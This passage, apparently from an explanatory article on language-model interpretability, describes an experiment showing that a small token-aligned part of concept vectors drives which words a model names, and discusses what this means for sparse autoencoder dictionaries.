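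They then obtained a vector for each concept by taking the model's activations when asked to talk about it and subtracting the average activations for a hundred other concepts. The 16 best-fitting token directions typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance. To test how much this part mattered, the researchers replaced it with the corresponding part of another concept's vector while the model was naming members of a category. The new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector, which held more than 90% of the variance, had this effect in only 5% of trials.

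The difference arises partly because the researchers selected the directions for their influence on the model's words and then measured its words. The choice of 16 was also somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers used proprietary models, with no known replication. Still, the experiment suggests that much of a concept's distributed pattern has little effect on whether the model names it. An SAE trained to reconstruct all the variance would use much of its capacity on that part of the pattern.

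The researchers found that only a small fraction of SAE latents lined up with the token directions. The others mostly represented grammar and other low-level properties of the text. An inventory limited to what a model can output would therefore be much shorter than a full dictionary, and probably more useful for finding out what the model is about to output. But it could miss tacit knowledge and intermediate steps that never become words. The category task would not reveal these omissions, because it tests only whether the model produces a particular word.
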